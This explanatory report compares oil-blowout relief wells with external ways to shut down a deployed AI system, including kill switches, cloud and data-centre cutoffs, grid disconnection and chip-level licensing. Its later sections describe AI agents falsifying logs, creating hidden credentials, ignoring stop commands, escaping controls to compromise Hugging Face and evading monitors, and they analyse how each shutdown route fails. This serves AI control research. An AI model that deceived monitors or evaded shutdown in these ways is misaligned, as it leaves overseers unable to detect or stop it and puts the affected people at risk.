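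SoCalGas began drilling a relief well on 4 December 2015, six weeks after it found the leak. The well reached its target thousands of feet down, and the crew stopped the blowout on 11 February 2016, 111 days into the leak, according to Blade's *Root Cause Analysis of the Uncontrolled Hydrocarbon Release from Aliso Canyon SS-25*. By then SoCalGas had moved 2,824 families out of the nearby Porter Ranch neighbourhood. The state's air regulator estimated that 109,000 metric tons of methane had escaped.

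The failed attempts to kill the well may also have made the leak worse. A California Senate paper describes the leak as becoming a blowout during those attempts, while Blade, the engineering firm that investigated the accident, attributes the blowout to the broken casing. Either way, if SoCalGas had begun the relief well within a week and drilled it at the same pace, the gas would have stopped about five weeks earlier.

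### Macondo: the cap got there first

The best-known relief well was drilled at Macondo, but it did not stop the oil. The blowout on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers, and the rig sank two days later. BP tried until 5 May to close the blowout preventer. It also lowered a containment dome, a large steel chamber, over a leak and later tried a top kill, but both failed (UT Jackson School of Geosciences, *Uncharted Waters*, 2013). Federal teams eventually estimated that the blown-out well had released 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, nearly five million in all (MIT Sloan, 2024).

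BP started its first relief well on 2 May. The US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, insisted on a second as a back-up, and drilling on it began on 17 May. Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, expected the drilling to take about 100 days. Other BP teams worked on faster methods, including a capping stack. They rehearsed its installation on land, and underwater robots fitted it to the well between 10 and 12 July.

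Closing the stack risked forcing oil into the rock, so the engineers agreed beforehand how to respond to the pressure they measured once it was shut. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a pressure below 6,000 psi meant that serious damage was likely and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500 psi, the test could run for its full 48 hours. Pressures in between were ambiguous, and the test could run for 24 hours.

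BP shut the stack on 15 July, stopping the oil after 87 days. The pressure was just over 6,600 psi, in the ambiguous range. That afternoon the government's scientific advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. A Coast Guard admiral reminded them that the agreed rules allowed 24 hours. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, used a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure curve to show that a partly drained reservoir could explain the low reading without a large leak. BP presented its own case for keeping the well shut, and the stack stayed closed.

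BP then proposed to kill the well from above without waiting for the relief well to reach it. The oil was no longer moving, so the crew could pump mud in slowly, a method called a static kill. The static kill worked, but it was delayed by the first relief well, which was by now only a few feet to the side of Macondo. The relief well's lower section was still bare rock, and BP and the government wanted casing and cement there first, so that it could not become a new path for the oil. A tropical storm drove the rig away and debris collected in the hole, so the crew did not finish the casing until 2 August.

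BP began pumping mud on 3 August, and by 11 p.m. the weight of the mud was holding back the reservoir. BP then pumped in cement, and on 8 August the incident commander, Thad Allen, reported that it had passed a pressure test.

### What the relief well added

The remaining doubt was about the annulus, the ring-shaped gap around the well's innermost casing. The static kill seemed to have pushed cement down the casing and up into the bottom of this gap. A four-hour pressure test indicated that the gap was sealed, and Allen said, "We have sealed the well at this point". But engineers could not tell whether the plug in the gap was thick and solid or thin and weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP to proceed with relief well as precaution* (2010). BP estimated that about 1,000 barrels of oil were trapped above the plug.

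Finishing the relief well could settle the matter, but mud and cement pumped into the gap might push the trapped oil up into the capping stack and damage it, or down through the new plug. In mid-August the drill was 50 feet (15 metres) from the target, about four days' work, but Allen delayed the last stretch until mid-September so that engineers could replace the failed blowout preventer and deal with the pressure problem, as PBS NewsHour's *Gulf Relief Well Completion Delayed to Mid-September* (2010) reported.

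Officials announced on 16 September that the relief well had intercepted the Macondo well, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Relief bore reaches BP's damaged well; endgame in sight* (2010). The interception succeeded on the first attempt, according to the Department of the Interior's *Statement of Secretaries Salazar and Chu on the Permanent Plugging of Macondo* (2010). BP then pumped cement through the relief well into the Macondo well's annulus. The cement passed its pressure tests, and the government declared the Macondo well dead on 19 September, 152 days after the blowout.

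The relief well also produced evidence about the accident. Allen said that none of the measurements suggested the annulus was connected to the reservoir (Bud's Offshore Energy, *Admiral Allen's statement*, 2010). This supported BP's view that the oil had come up inside the casing and not around it. Bud's Offshore Energy is the blog of Elmer Danenberger, a retired regulator who had worked on the government's blowout studies. Another post on the blog, *Relief well contributed to the autopsy and burial of Macondo* (2010), notes that BP had asked the government to consider doing without the relief well, and calls the request reasonable because ordinary plugging methods could have secured the annulus. It also suggests that the finding about the oil's path helped BP's legal defence.

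Allen defended the caution in Marine Link's *Admiral Allen Statement on Completion of Relief Well* (2010), explaining that the government had insisted on "robust redundancy measures" to avoid doing further harm. Danenberger's argument is strong for August, when the well was already full of mud and cement, but much weaker for May or June, when nobody knew whether a cap would hold. If the advisers had got their way on 15 July, the oil would have flowed again and the relief well would have been the main hope of stopping it. At 53,000 barrels a day, each extra week would have released about 370,000 barrels.

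### Where the time goes

IOGP gives no typical total time for a relief well, because the time depends on how far away the rig is, how deep the target lies and how many ranging runs the crew needs. Its only estimate is two to three days for the last stage, when the crew cuts into the target well, kills it and monitors it to make sure it stays dead. Lost mud can prolong this stage.

Montara, Macondo and Aliso Canyon have enough dates for a rough comparison. Crews waited 12 days to start drilling at Macondo, about 24 at Montara and 42 at Aliso Canyon. Once drilling began, they took about 50 days to stop the flow at Montara and 69 at Aliso Canyon. The first Macondo relief well took 137 days to reach its target, but this includes the storm and the weeks when Allen held the crew back.

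At Montara and Aliso Canyon, about a third of the total time passed before drilling of the relief well began. At Montara, missing the target and redrilling added another 26 days between the first attempt and the hit. A company can shorten the first delay by having a rig and a plan ready. The second delay depends more on luck and on the quality of the target well's survey records and the ranging tools.

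### How far to trust the record

Relief wells helped to end four of these five blowouts and completed the seal at the fifth, Macondo. However, five famous cases cannot give a success rate. Companies use relief wells on blowouts that every other method has failed to stop, so these successes came in unusually hard cases. On the other hand, a relief well that a company abandoned after another method worked, like the two in the MMS study, attracts little attention.

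According to IOGP, companies drilled most relief wells in recent years to permanently seal wells they could no longer safely enter from the surface, not to stop blowouts. These jobs show that crews can find a well underground and seal it from the side, but they are much weaker evidence that crews can kill a well that is flowing hard. Including them in the count would make relief wells look better tested against blowouts than they are.

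Eventual success is also an easy standard to meet, because a crew that misses can back up and try again, as the one at Montara did. Waiting can even help, since a reservoir loses pressure as it empties and usually becomes easier to kill. People trying to stop an AI deployment could not be this patient if it could move between attempts. Even for wells, the damage done before the flow stops matters as much as whether the relief well eventually works, and by that measure the record is poor. The relief wells at Ixtoc I, Montara and Aliso Canyon all came after months of pollution, and at Macondo oil would have flowed into the Gulf for several more weeks without the cap.

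| Case | Blowout began | Relief well | What stopped the flow | Days until the flow stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ixtoc I | 3 June 1979 | Two drilled | Relief wells contributed | About 290 |
| Saga 2/4-14 | 1989 | Hit without a redrill after ranging | Relief well | – |
| Montara | 21 August 2009 | Hit on the fifth attempt | Relief well, with a second, heavier mud | 75 |
| Macondo | 20 April 2010 | Hit on the first attempt, after 149 days | Capping stack | 87 |
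| Aliso Canyon | 23 October 2015 | Begun after 42 days | Relief well, after at least six failed kills from the top | 111 |

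## Who must be ready to drill a relief well, and how independent is it?

A company can do much of the preparation for a relief well before it drills the original well. IOGP divides this preparation into two documents. The feasibility assessment covers one planned well, or a typical well in a field where the company plans several. The response plan covers a whole company, region or drilling campaign and assigns emergency roles.

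### Testing the rescue on paper

A feasibility assessment starts with the worst blowout the planned well could have. Engineers estimate the flow from the reservoir's expected pressure, thickness and permeability (how easily fluid moves through the rock) and from the width of the well. They generally make the cautious assumption that nothing inside the well obstructs the flow, because an obstruction would add friction and make the well easier to kill.

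They then plan the relief well as if the blowout had happened, choosing drilling sites, a kill point, the depth at which to start ranging, a path and the casing. From these they calculate how dense the mud must be, how much is needed, and how fast and at what pressure the pumps must deliver it. They add a margin and compare the result with what the available rigs can do. If one rig cannot pump enough, they can add pumps, move the kill point or plan a second relief well, and then recalculate.

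For some well designs, no relief well would work. In the earlier worked example, a relief well that joined the target at 2,000 metres would have fractured the rock before it stopped the flow. An assessment would reveal this before anyone drilled the target, while the company could still reconsider its design, as IOGP advises. It could set casing deeper, to allow a deeper kill point, or use narrower casing, which slows a blowout and adds friction during a kill. Narrower casing also limits how much oil the well can produce, so the safer design may cost the company money for years.

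Many wells never get an assessment this thorough. Thomas Selbekk, an engineer who worked on the Macondo kill team, writes in JPT that companies usually hire consultants to simulate blowouts and kills. Because this is expensive, they often do it only for exploration wells and wells they expect to be hard to kill. Nobody had run such simulations for Macondo or Montara before they blew out. Montara had normal pressure and would have looked easy to kill. Selbekk has a commercial interest in the argument, because he is an executive at a well-design software company and wants simulations to become a standard part of such software. But his two examples show the weakness of assessing only the wells that look dangerous.

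### People, rigs and records

The response plan fits into an incident command system, a standard chain of command for emergencies. In IOGP's example, one director oversees separate groups for the relief well, capping, containment and work on the failed well. The relief well's supervisor has four unit leaders, responsible for building the well, intercepting the target, killing it and running the rig. With separate groups, drilling can go ahead while other people try faster methods. The National Energy Board (2015), then the regulator for drilling in Canada's Arctic waters, expected a company to keep trying every other available method while it prepared and drilled the relief well.

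The company also needs a rig. Under a mutual-aid agreement, companies promise to help one another in an emergency, which can include releasing a rig from its normal work. IOGP wants the contracts ready in advance, but in a remote region with little drilling, a rig could still take a long time to arrive. A company may do better to start with the first rig it can get and bring in a more powerful one for the interception and kill. In the US Arctic, the federal regulation *30 C.F.R. § 550.220* requires companies to disclose any mutual-aid agreements in their exploration plans and estimate how long a relief well would take.

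Even with a rig on site, the planners depend on records of the target well. IOGP's list includes:

- the target's planned and surveyed path, its casing and the equipment in the hole
- surveys of nearby wells
- maps of the seabed and of shallow gas, with data on wind, waves and currents
- the reservoir's pressure, temperature and permeability, and the pressure at which the rock fractures
- the composition and density of the oil or gas.

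Planners often get the drilling records from the company's well engineering manager or the rig superintendent, and the reservoir data from the company's reservoir engineer. A blowout can destroy the rig, so a copy needs to be kept somewhere else.

### What the rules require

Most of this is industry practice. Norway has NORSOK D-010, an industry standard on well integrity, and the trade body Offshore Energies UK publishes guidelines on relief well planning. Both were current references when IOGP published its guide in October 2024. *Abandoning Arctic offshore drilling policy will put species and habitat at risk*, by the Canadian environmental law group Ecojustice, lists Norway, the United Kingdom and Greenland among the countries with policies similar to Canada's. The rules for the US and Canadian Arctic impose specific legal duties.

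The US rule, section 250.472 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to exploration wells that companies drill from mobile rigs in the Beaufort and Chukchi seas, north of Alaska. Once drilling passes the surface casing, the steel pipe that lines the upper part of the hole, the company must have access to a second rig. That rig must be close enough to arrive, drill a relief well, kill the original well and permanently close both before the sea ice returns and within 45 days of the loss of control, according to PocketLaw's *What are the relief rig requirements for the Arctic OCS?*. A company may propose another method if it is at least as safe and can also kill and permanently plug the well, the latter condition according to FindLaw's *What are the relief rig requirements for the Arctic OCS?*.

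This rule dates from 2016 and may not last. The Department of the Interior proposed to loosen it in December 2020, withdrew the plan in June 2021 and published a new proposal on 6 August 2026, with comments open until 5 October. BSEE (2026), the bureau that regulates offshore safety, told tribal leaders in a letter that the department had merged it into a new Marine Minerals Administration in July and that all existing rules remained in force. The 2016 rule therefore applies until the department issues a final replacement.

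In Canada, National Energy Board policy required companies to show that they could drill a relief well and kill a blowout within the same drilling season. An applicant had to name the rig, identify at least two sites and confirm that the vessels, equipment and specialists would be available. In 2014 Imperial Oil and Chevron each asked to meet the policy's aim in another way. The board agreed to rule on whether Imperial's method would "meet or exceed" the policy's intended outcome, according to its *Imperial Oil Resources Ventures Limited*. The policy was still in the board's filing requirements in September 2015.

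The Canada Energy Regulator (CER) has since replaced the board. Its *North and offshore* explains that CER officers can approve equivalents or exemptions if they are satisfied that the level of safety would be the same. It also lists a government order, amended in 2021, that prohibits certain activities in Arctic offshore waters.

| | US Arctic rule of 2016 | US proposal of 2026 | Canadian policy |
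|---|---|---|---|
| Relief rig | Second rig, within reach once drilling passes the surface casing | Optional if the company installs a shut-off device on the seabed | Company names the rig and confirms that it is available |
| Deadline for the kill | Before the ice returns, and within 45 days | Within 45 days | Same drilling season |
| Test for another method | At least as safe, and able to plug the well permanently | The seabed device is itself an approved option | Must meet or exceed the policy's intended outcome |

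These duties have applied to very little drilling. By April 2020, companies had given up the only leases where projects might have fallen under the US rule's capping requirements, according to the Department of the Interior's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2020). A draft federal leasing programme from November 2025 proposes six Arctic lease sales, which could change this.

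### A cap or a standby rig?

Besides the relief rig, the 2016 rule requires a company to have a capping stack that can reach the well within 24 hours and systems that can arrive within seven days to collect the escaping oil. The 2026 proposal would keep the 24-hour limit but let the company replace the relief rig with a subsea isolation device, a shut-off device that the company installs on the seabed beforehand and operates with a remote vehicle.

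The main argument against the standby rig is its cost. Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026), which the site labels as AI-drafted, reports a government estimate that making the rig optional would save companies $161.5 million a year under the busier of two drilling scenarios. The government's analysis lists the lost safety benefit as "Unquantified". The industry association NOIA (2026) says it objected in 2016 that parts of the rule added significant cost without a matching gain in safety.

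Elmer Danenberger, the retired regulator, goes further on Bud's Offshore Energy, arguing that the requirement prevents exploration, adds operational risk and protects nothing, because there is at least a 50% chance that a relief well would take longer than 45 days. The record supports him on timing. Drilling alone took more than 45 days at both Montara and Aliso Canyon, so even a rig waiting nearby would not have met the limit. According to AFP's *Canada unveils Arctic drilling* (2011), oil companies in Canada had also argued that no crew could finish a relief well before winter if a well blew out late in the short Arctic season.

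But a late relief well can still be better than none. WWF-Canada's *NEB report provides "relief" on Arctic offshore drilling* defends the Canadian policy as a precaution against a blowout that runs all winter. A company with no rig within reach when the ice closes in may have to wait until the next season to start a relief well. Canada's oil industry was divided over the policy. Imperial and Chevron told the board that it was "not feasible" in deep Arctic water, while a manager at their trade association told a parliamentary committee that the association supported it, as openparliament.ca records.

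Supporters of the rig also doubt that a cap would work where companies want to drill. Gas from a blowout in shallow water churns up the sea directly above the well, which endangers any vessel trying to lower a capping stack. A 2018 study for the US regulator found that this was likely to impair capping in water shallower than 984 feet (300 metres). Most past exploration in the Beaufort and Chukchi seas took place in water no deeper than 167 feet (51 metres). Waves and ice also limit when crews can install a cap. In open water, they could generally do so safely only from late September to October in the explored part of the Chukchi Sea, and from late August to about mid-October in the Beaufort.

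The same study found that relief-well drilling was possible for more of the year than capping. The Department of the Interior used the study in 2020 to justify dropping the seven-day deadline for the collection systems, since a company could not always install them safely. That argument is reasonable for those systems, but it also strengthens the case for keeping a relief rig. The study mentions one possible remedy, equipment that lets a vessel lower a cap from one side.

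A seabed isolation device avoids the installation problem because it is already in place, and it could close a well weeks before a relief well could reach it. It still acts on the top of the same well, so it carries the same risk as a cap if the casing has broken further down. It also only shuts the well, while the 2016 rule requires any alternative to the rig to plug the well permanently. Even Danenberger, who wants to drop the rig requirement, is unsure that the device would reduce the risk of a blowout, given how many valves a blowout preventer already has. He would rely on well design, careful checks of casing and cement, and standby capping equipment.

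Whether the standby rig is worth $161.5 million a year depends on how rare such an emergency is, because the rig would have to prevent at least that much damage in an average year. If Arctic drilling led to one blowout a century that only a relief well could stop, the rig would have to prevent about $16 billion of damage each time. If such a blowout happened once every thousand years, it would have to prevent about $160 billion. Danenberger believes that good practice can cut the probability of a sustained oil blowout to one in a million or less, which would make the rig very hard to justify. The MMS record of short-lived drilling blowouts also supports his view.

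But his estimate assumes that companies carry out the checks properly, and a last resort is meant for the times when they don't. Opponents of the rig argue convincingly that it is expensive and would seldom be needed. Their claim that a cap or an isolation device can replace it is weaker, because neither can stop the flow from below when the top of the well is unreachable or the casing has failed.

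### A separate well under the same management

A relief well depends very little on the target well's equipment, so a fault in that equipment does not disable it. But the same company is usually responsible for both wells. BP, PTTEP and SoCalGas each ran the work to stop their own blowouts. All three used outside contractors, and the government closely supervised BP's work at Macondo.

One mistake can therefore affect both wells. If a company has underestimated the reservoir's pressure, its original well may be too weak, and a relief well based on the same estimate may have too little mud or pumping power. Ranging lets the crew correct errors in the original well's recorded position. They have no equally direct check on the reservoir data, although the blowout's behaviour gives some clues.

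Managers can also persist in their misjudgements, as SoCalGas's repeated attempts to kill the Aliso Canyon well from the top suggest. Outside specialists reduce this risk, but they usually work for the company and depend on the information it gives them.

The arrangement works as well as it does largely because the company wants the blowout to end. It is losing oil it hoped to sell, and its liability grows every day. So relief wells are good evidence that separate equipment can stop a failed system, but they provide hardly any evidence about what happens when the owner would rather keep the system running, as an AI operator might.

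Regulators can counter a reluctant or mistaken company to some extent. BSEE says it can issue permits, inspect, investigate, summon witnesses, impose penalties, and suspend or cancel activities. In the Arctic, it can also order tests of the capping equipment and direct its use after a loss of control. The National Energy Board required applicants to explain how government agencies would join the chain of command, where appropriate through a unified command in which the company and the agencies manage the response together.

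At Macondo, federal officials insisted on the second relief well, controlled when the first could finish, and had their own scientists to check BP's reading of the data. They could overrule BP, but it still supplied the rigs and contractors. To replace the company, officials would have had to find other rigs, crews and specialists, mostly from the same industry.

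## Who can already stop a deployed AI system from outside?

Several companies outside an AI deployment can already cut off services it relies on, whereas the federal officials at Macondo had no rig of their own. These companies routinely cut off customers who break their rules or don't pay. Each can stop only part of a deployment, and some of these cutoffs depend on the operator more than they seem to.

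*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by intervention level, the layer at which someone could stop a deployment. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown. They need not have developed the AI or own it. Most levels offer both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network company can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or everything in the building. Broader actions disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

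The right level also depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, and more coordination between those who control them.

| Level | Who controls it | What it switches off | What else stops | What would defeat it |
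|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that serves the model | The model's answers | Other products on the same account, or every customer's if the developer withdraws the model | Weights on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Credentials and accounts | Banks, email providers and other issuers | The agent's ability to pay, send or log in | People and programs that share the account | Credentials nobody knows about |
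| Agent software | The operator | The program that turns the model's answers into actions | Usually only that agent's work | An unwilling operator, or a copy elsewhere |
| Network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Traffic to and from the machines | Other customers' traffic, if the block is broad | A single missed path |
| Chips | The cloud provider that rents them out | Computing on those chips | Anything else running on them | Chips at another provider, or the operator's own |
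| Data centre | The company that runs the building | Servers, rooms or the whole site | Other customers' computing | A company that refuses, can't be reached or has itself been hacked |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Supply from the grid | Possibly the neighbours' supply | Backup generators and private power plants |

### An agent its developer cannot stop

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sorts the possible responses into six levels, with the least precise and most costly last. In its hypothetical example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space and power. Over several weeks the agent breaks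 into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

1. Detection and monitoring, by the developer or operator. The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.
2. Voluntary disconnection from the network and cancelling credentials, by the developer or cloud provider. The agent has created extra credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel.
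3. Shutting down the model, by the developer. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines it runs on.
4. Shutting down the facility, by the company that runs the data centre. That company may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order it to act, but this would take time.
5. Forced disconnection from the network, by internet carriers, exchanges and the colocation company. Officials would have to reach many private companies, one missed path would leave the agent connected, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both.
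6. Disconnection from the electricity grid, by the utility, grid operator or government. Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may be using computers in another country.

In this case, the developer gave up its ability to shut off the model when it signed the licence, without the agent doing anything. Similarly, a company can drill a well that no relief well could kill. A licence that kept a way to disable the model might have preserved the third rung, but only if the firm couldn't remove that mechanism.

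The first two failures are partly documented. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and say agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. The rest of the case is hypothetical, and the authors chose it because a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system with identifiable hardware. But if officials can identify the hardware, the fourth rung looks more promising than the sixth, because the company running the building can reach the machines directly.

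According to Colgan and colleagues, all the earlier rungs could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the agent has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. A capable agent could cause all of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people responsible. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup, so six rungs offer much less protection than six independent safeguards would.

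### Model access, credentials and agent software

A stop command typed to an agent is only more text for the model to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated instructions to stop. She had to cut it off another way.

A switch in the software around the model is more reliable. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has developed one called Agent Kill Switch. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But the operator decides when to use the switch, so it is like a blowout preventer bought from a supplier.

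OpenAI's emergency procedure covers agents that it both develops and runs, so nobody outside the company controls it. An AI system monitors the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before that breach.

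Such a procedure also depends on the monitor noticing the problem. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures may not apply to everyday misbehaviour. They do show that an operator with a good off-switch may not realise it should use it.

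A developer has more independence when another company is the operator and the model runs on the developer's own service. It can close the furniture maker's account without asking, and every instance on that account loses its model at once. It could also withdraw the model from all customers, but this would stop every other product that relies on it. That could be serious, because *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core workings of critical infrastructure in the US. Neither measure affects weights running elsewhere, so a developer that has published its weights has no switch at this level.

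Companies that issue credentials can also act alone. The furniture maker's bank could freeze the payment account while the agent was still running, and the agent could then order planks but not pay for them. Employees who use the same account would also be locked out. Each issuer can see only its own accounts, while the operator normally has the full list of what the agent can use. If the agent has been secretly adding to that list, the operator's copy is incomplete too.

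### Cloud accounts, cables and buildings

A cloud provider can suspend an operator's account, reduce its allocation of chips or refuse to run a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and classes this one as deployable now. Providers also keep their own records of how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity those chips use. An agent that falsified the operator's logs would still leave traces in these records, unless it had also broken into the provider's systems.

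The records show how much computing a customer does but little about its purpose. Researchers have used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Running a finished model is harder to spot than training one because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, it takes far less computing, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Even if a provider knew that the furniture maker was running an AI agent, it could not tell from the customer's bills whether the agent was buying timber or hacking into hospital computers.

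Suspending an account also has limited reach. Ansari notes that a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and that a suspension doesn't affect machines the customer owns.

If responders know which building the machines are in, disconnecting them is easy. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer considers a global cut-off almost impossible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also judge that controls at the data centre face no technological hurdles. They give software controls and controls built into chips their lowest rating, which is for ideas that lack even a working prototype.

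Unplugging the network cable leaves the model running but cuts it off from outside users and systems. This is less disruptive than a shutdown, and investigators can still examine the machines. Disconnecting it does not recall anything the model has already sent, or stop programs it has started on other machines.

Cutting the power inside the building is more drastic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how staff could disconnect the whole data centre from both its main and backup supplies, or unplug only certain chips or servers. Cameras or inspectors could confirm that the selected machines were off. Disconnecting the whole site would also stop any important non-AI computing there, so the paper advises against housing such computing with AI. Like the choice of casing in a well, that decision has to be made before an emergency.

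### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently stop an AI system quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. The paper calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and identifies five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the machines, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. It also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

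Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site urgently. The rules also weren't written for a building whose computers could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself to another site. This legal obstacle matters most in a moderate emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard it if civilisation were at stake, and they exclude agents that can move faster than anyone can issue an order, because cutting the power would probably fail against those anyway.

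Changing the law would not solve the problem of backup power. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running when they lose grid power, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. Quartz (2026) reports that data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to their generators at once, and the grid operator and local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses a loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia. A utility that suddenly disconnected a very large data centre could therefore disturb other customers' supply while the AI inside kept working. Disconnecting a single site would be a smaller shock than losing many at once, though, and the utility could prepare for it.

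US officials already rely on data centres being able to leave the grid without shutting down. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators and leave more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup supplies (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). The authorities can use these powers to take a data centre off the grid, but doing so doesn't turn off its computers.

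Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 GW of off-grid gas plants to supply them, according to *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Developers may never build many of these plants, but no utility could switch off the ones they do build. Officials who wanted to cut all power to such a site, or to one with generators, would need the staff's help or would have to stop the fuel supply and wait for the power to run out.

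### Off-switches inside the chips

An off-switch built into the chip would work whatever the source of electricity. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block would allow a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, only with recent permission from outside.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls doesn't work.
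2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip and the chip's calculations go wrong.

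The authoriser stops a chip by not sending the next licence. Petrie chose this method because an "off" signal may never reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the calculating circuits around them.

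Petrie suggests that a licence last for a period such as days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. But if a licence covered three days of work at full speed, a misbehaving deployment could continue at that speed for up to three days after the authoriser stopped renewing it. It could continue for longer if it worked slowly, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that chips could require a message every minute. This would stop a deployment much sooner, but a two-minute network fault would also stop every other chip waiting for its message.

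The authoriser's secret keys would be another weakness. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would keep backups in several places and require several independent parties to approve the keys' use. The authoriser would also have to know which chips the deployment was using, because a licence covers a chip and everything running on it.

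Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip down as a milder alternative in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, they restricted the chip's access to fast memory. The strongest restrictions cut performance on typical AI calculations by about 80%, so the same work would take five times as long. The slowdown took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second. Slowing the chip would give responders time to investigate, but the agent could still do harm at the lower speed. Like Petrie's design, this method needs someone else to detect the misbehaviour.

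Some of the parts for a chip-level switch already exist. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture, a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and a way to prove its state to a remote party. It also counts its own calculations, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Under a related proposal called offline licensing, an AI chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired.

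The switch does not exist, since no AI chip has Petrie's blocks and nobody has built a tamper-resistant counter or set up the organisation that would issue licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that manufacturers would have to add the capability to future chips, probably because a law or treaty required it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Operators could keep using older chips without a licence until those chips wore out.

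### Which routes are separate from the operator?

An outside way to stop an AI agent is independent of the operator only if it still works when the operator refuses to help or when the agent has deceived the operator. Stop mechanisms in the agent's software fail this test, no matter who wrote them. A model's developer passes if it runs the model on its own machines for another company, but not if it is also the operator or has handed over the weights. A bank can freeze an account without the operator's consent, but it may need the operator's help to identify the agent's other accounts.

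The utility can cut power to a data centre without the operator's logs or password, but this stops the AI system only if people at the data centre also turn off the generators. When the operator owns the building, those people are its own staff, so the utility still depends on the operator even though it seems to be the most independent owner of a switch.

Cloud providers and colocation companies are the best outside routes available today. They can reach the machines, and cloud providers have records that the operator didn't write. But they are only partly independent, because the operator is a paying customer. Sometimes they aren't independent at all, as when Google runs its own Gemini models in its own data centres. Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a simple switch, because shutting a system down costs them money and may help their competitors.

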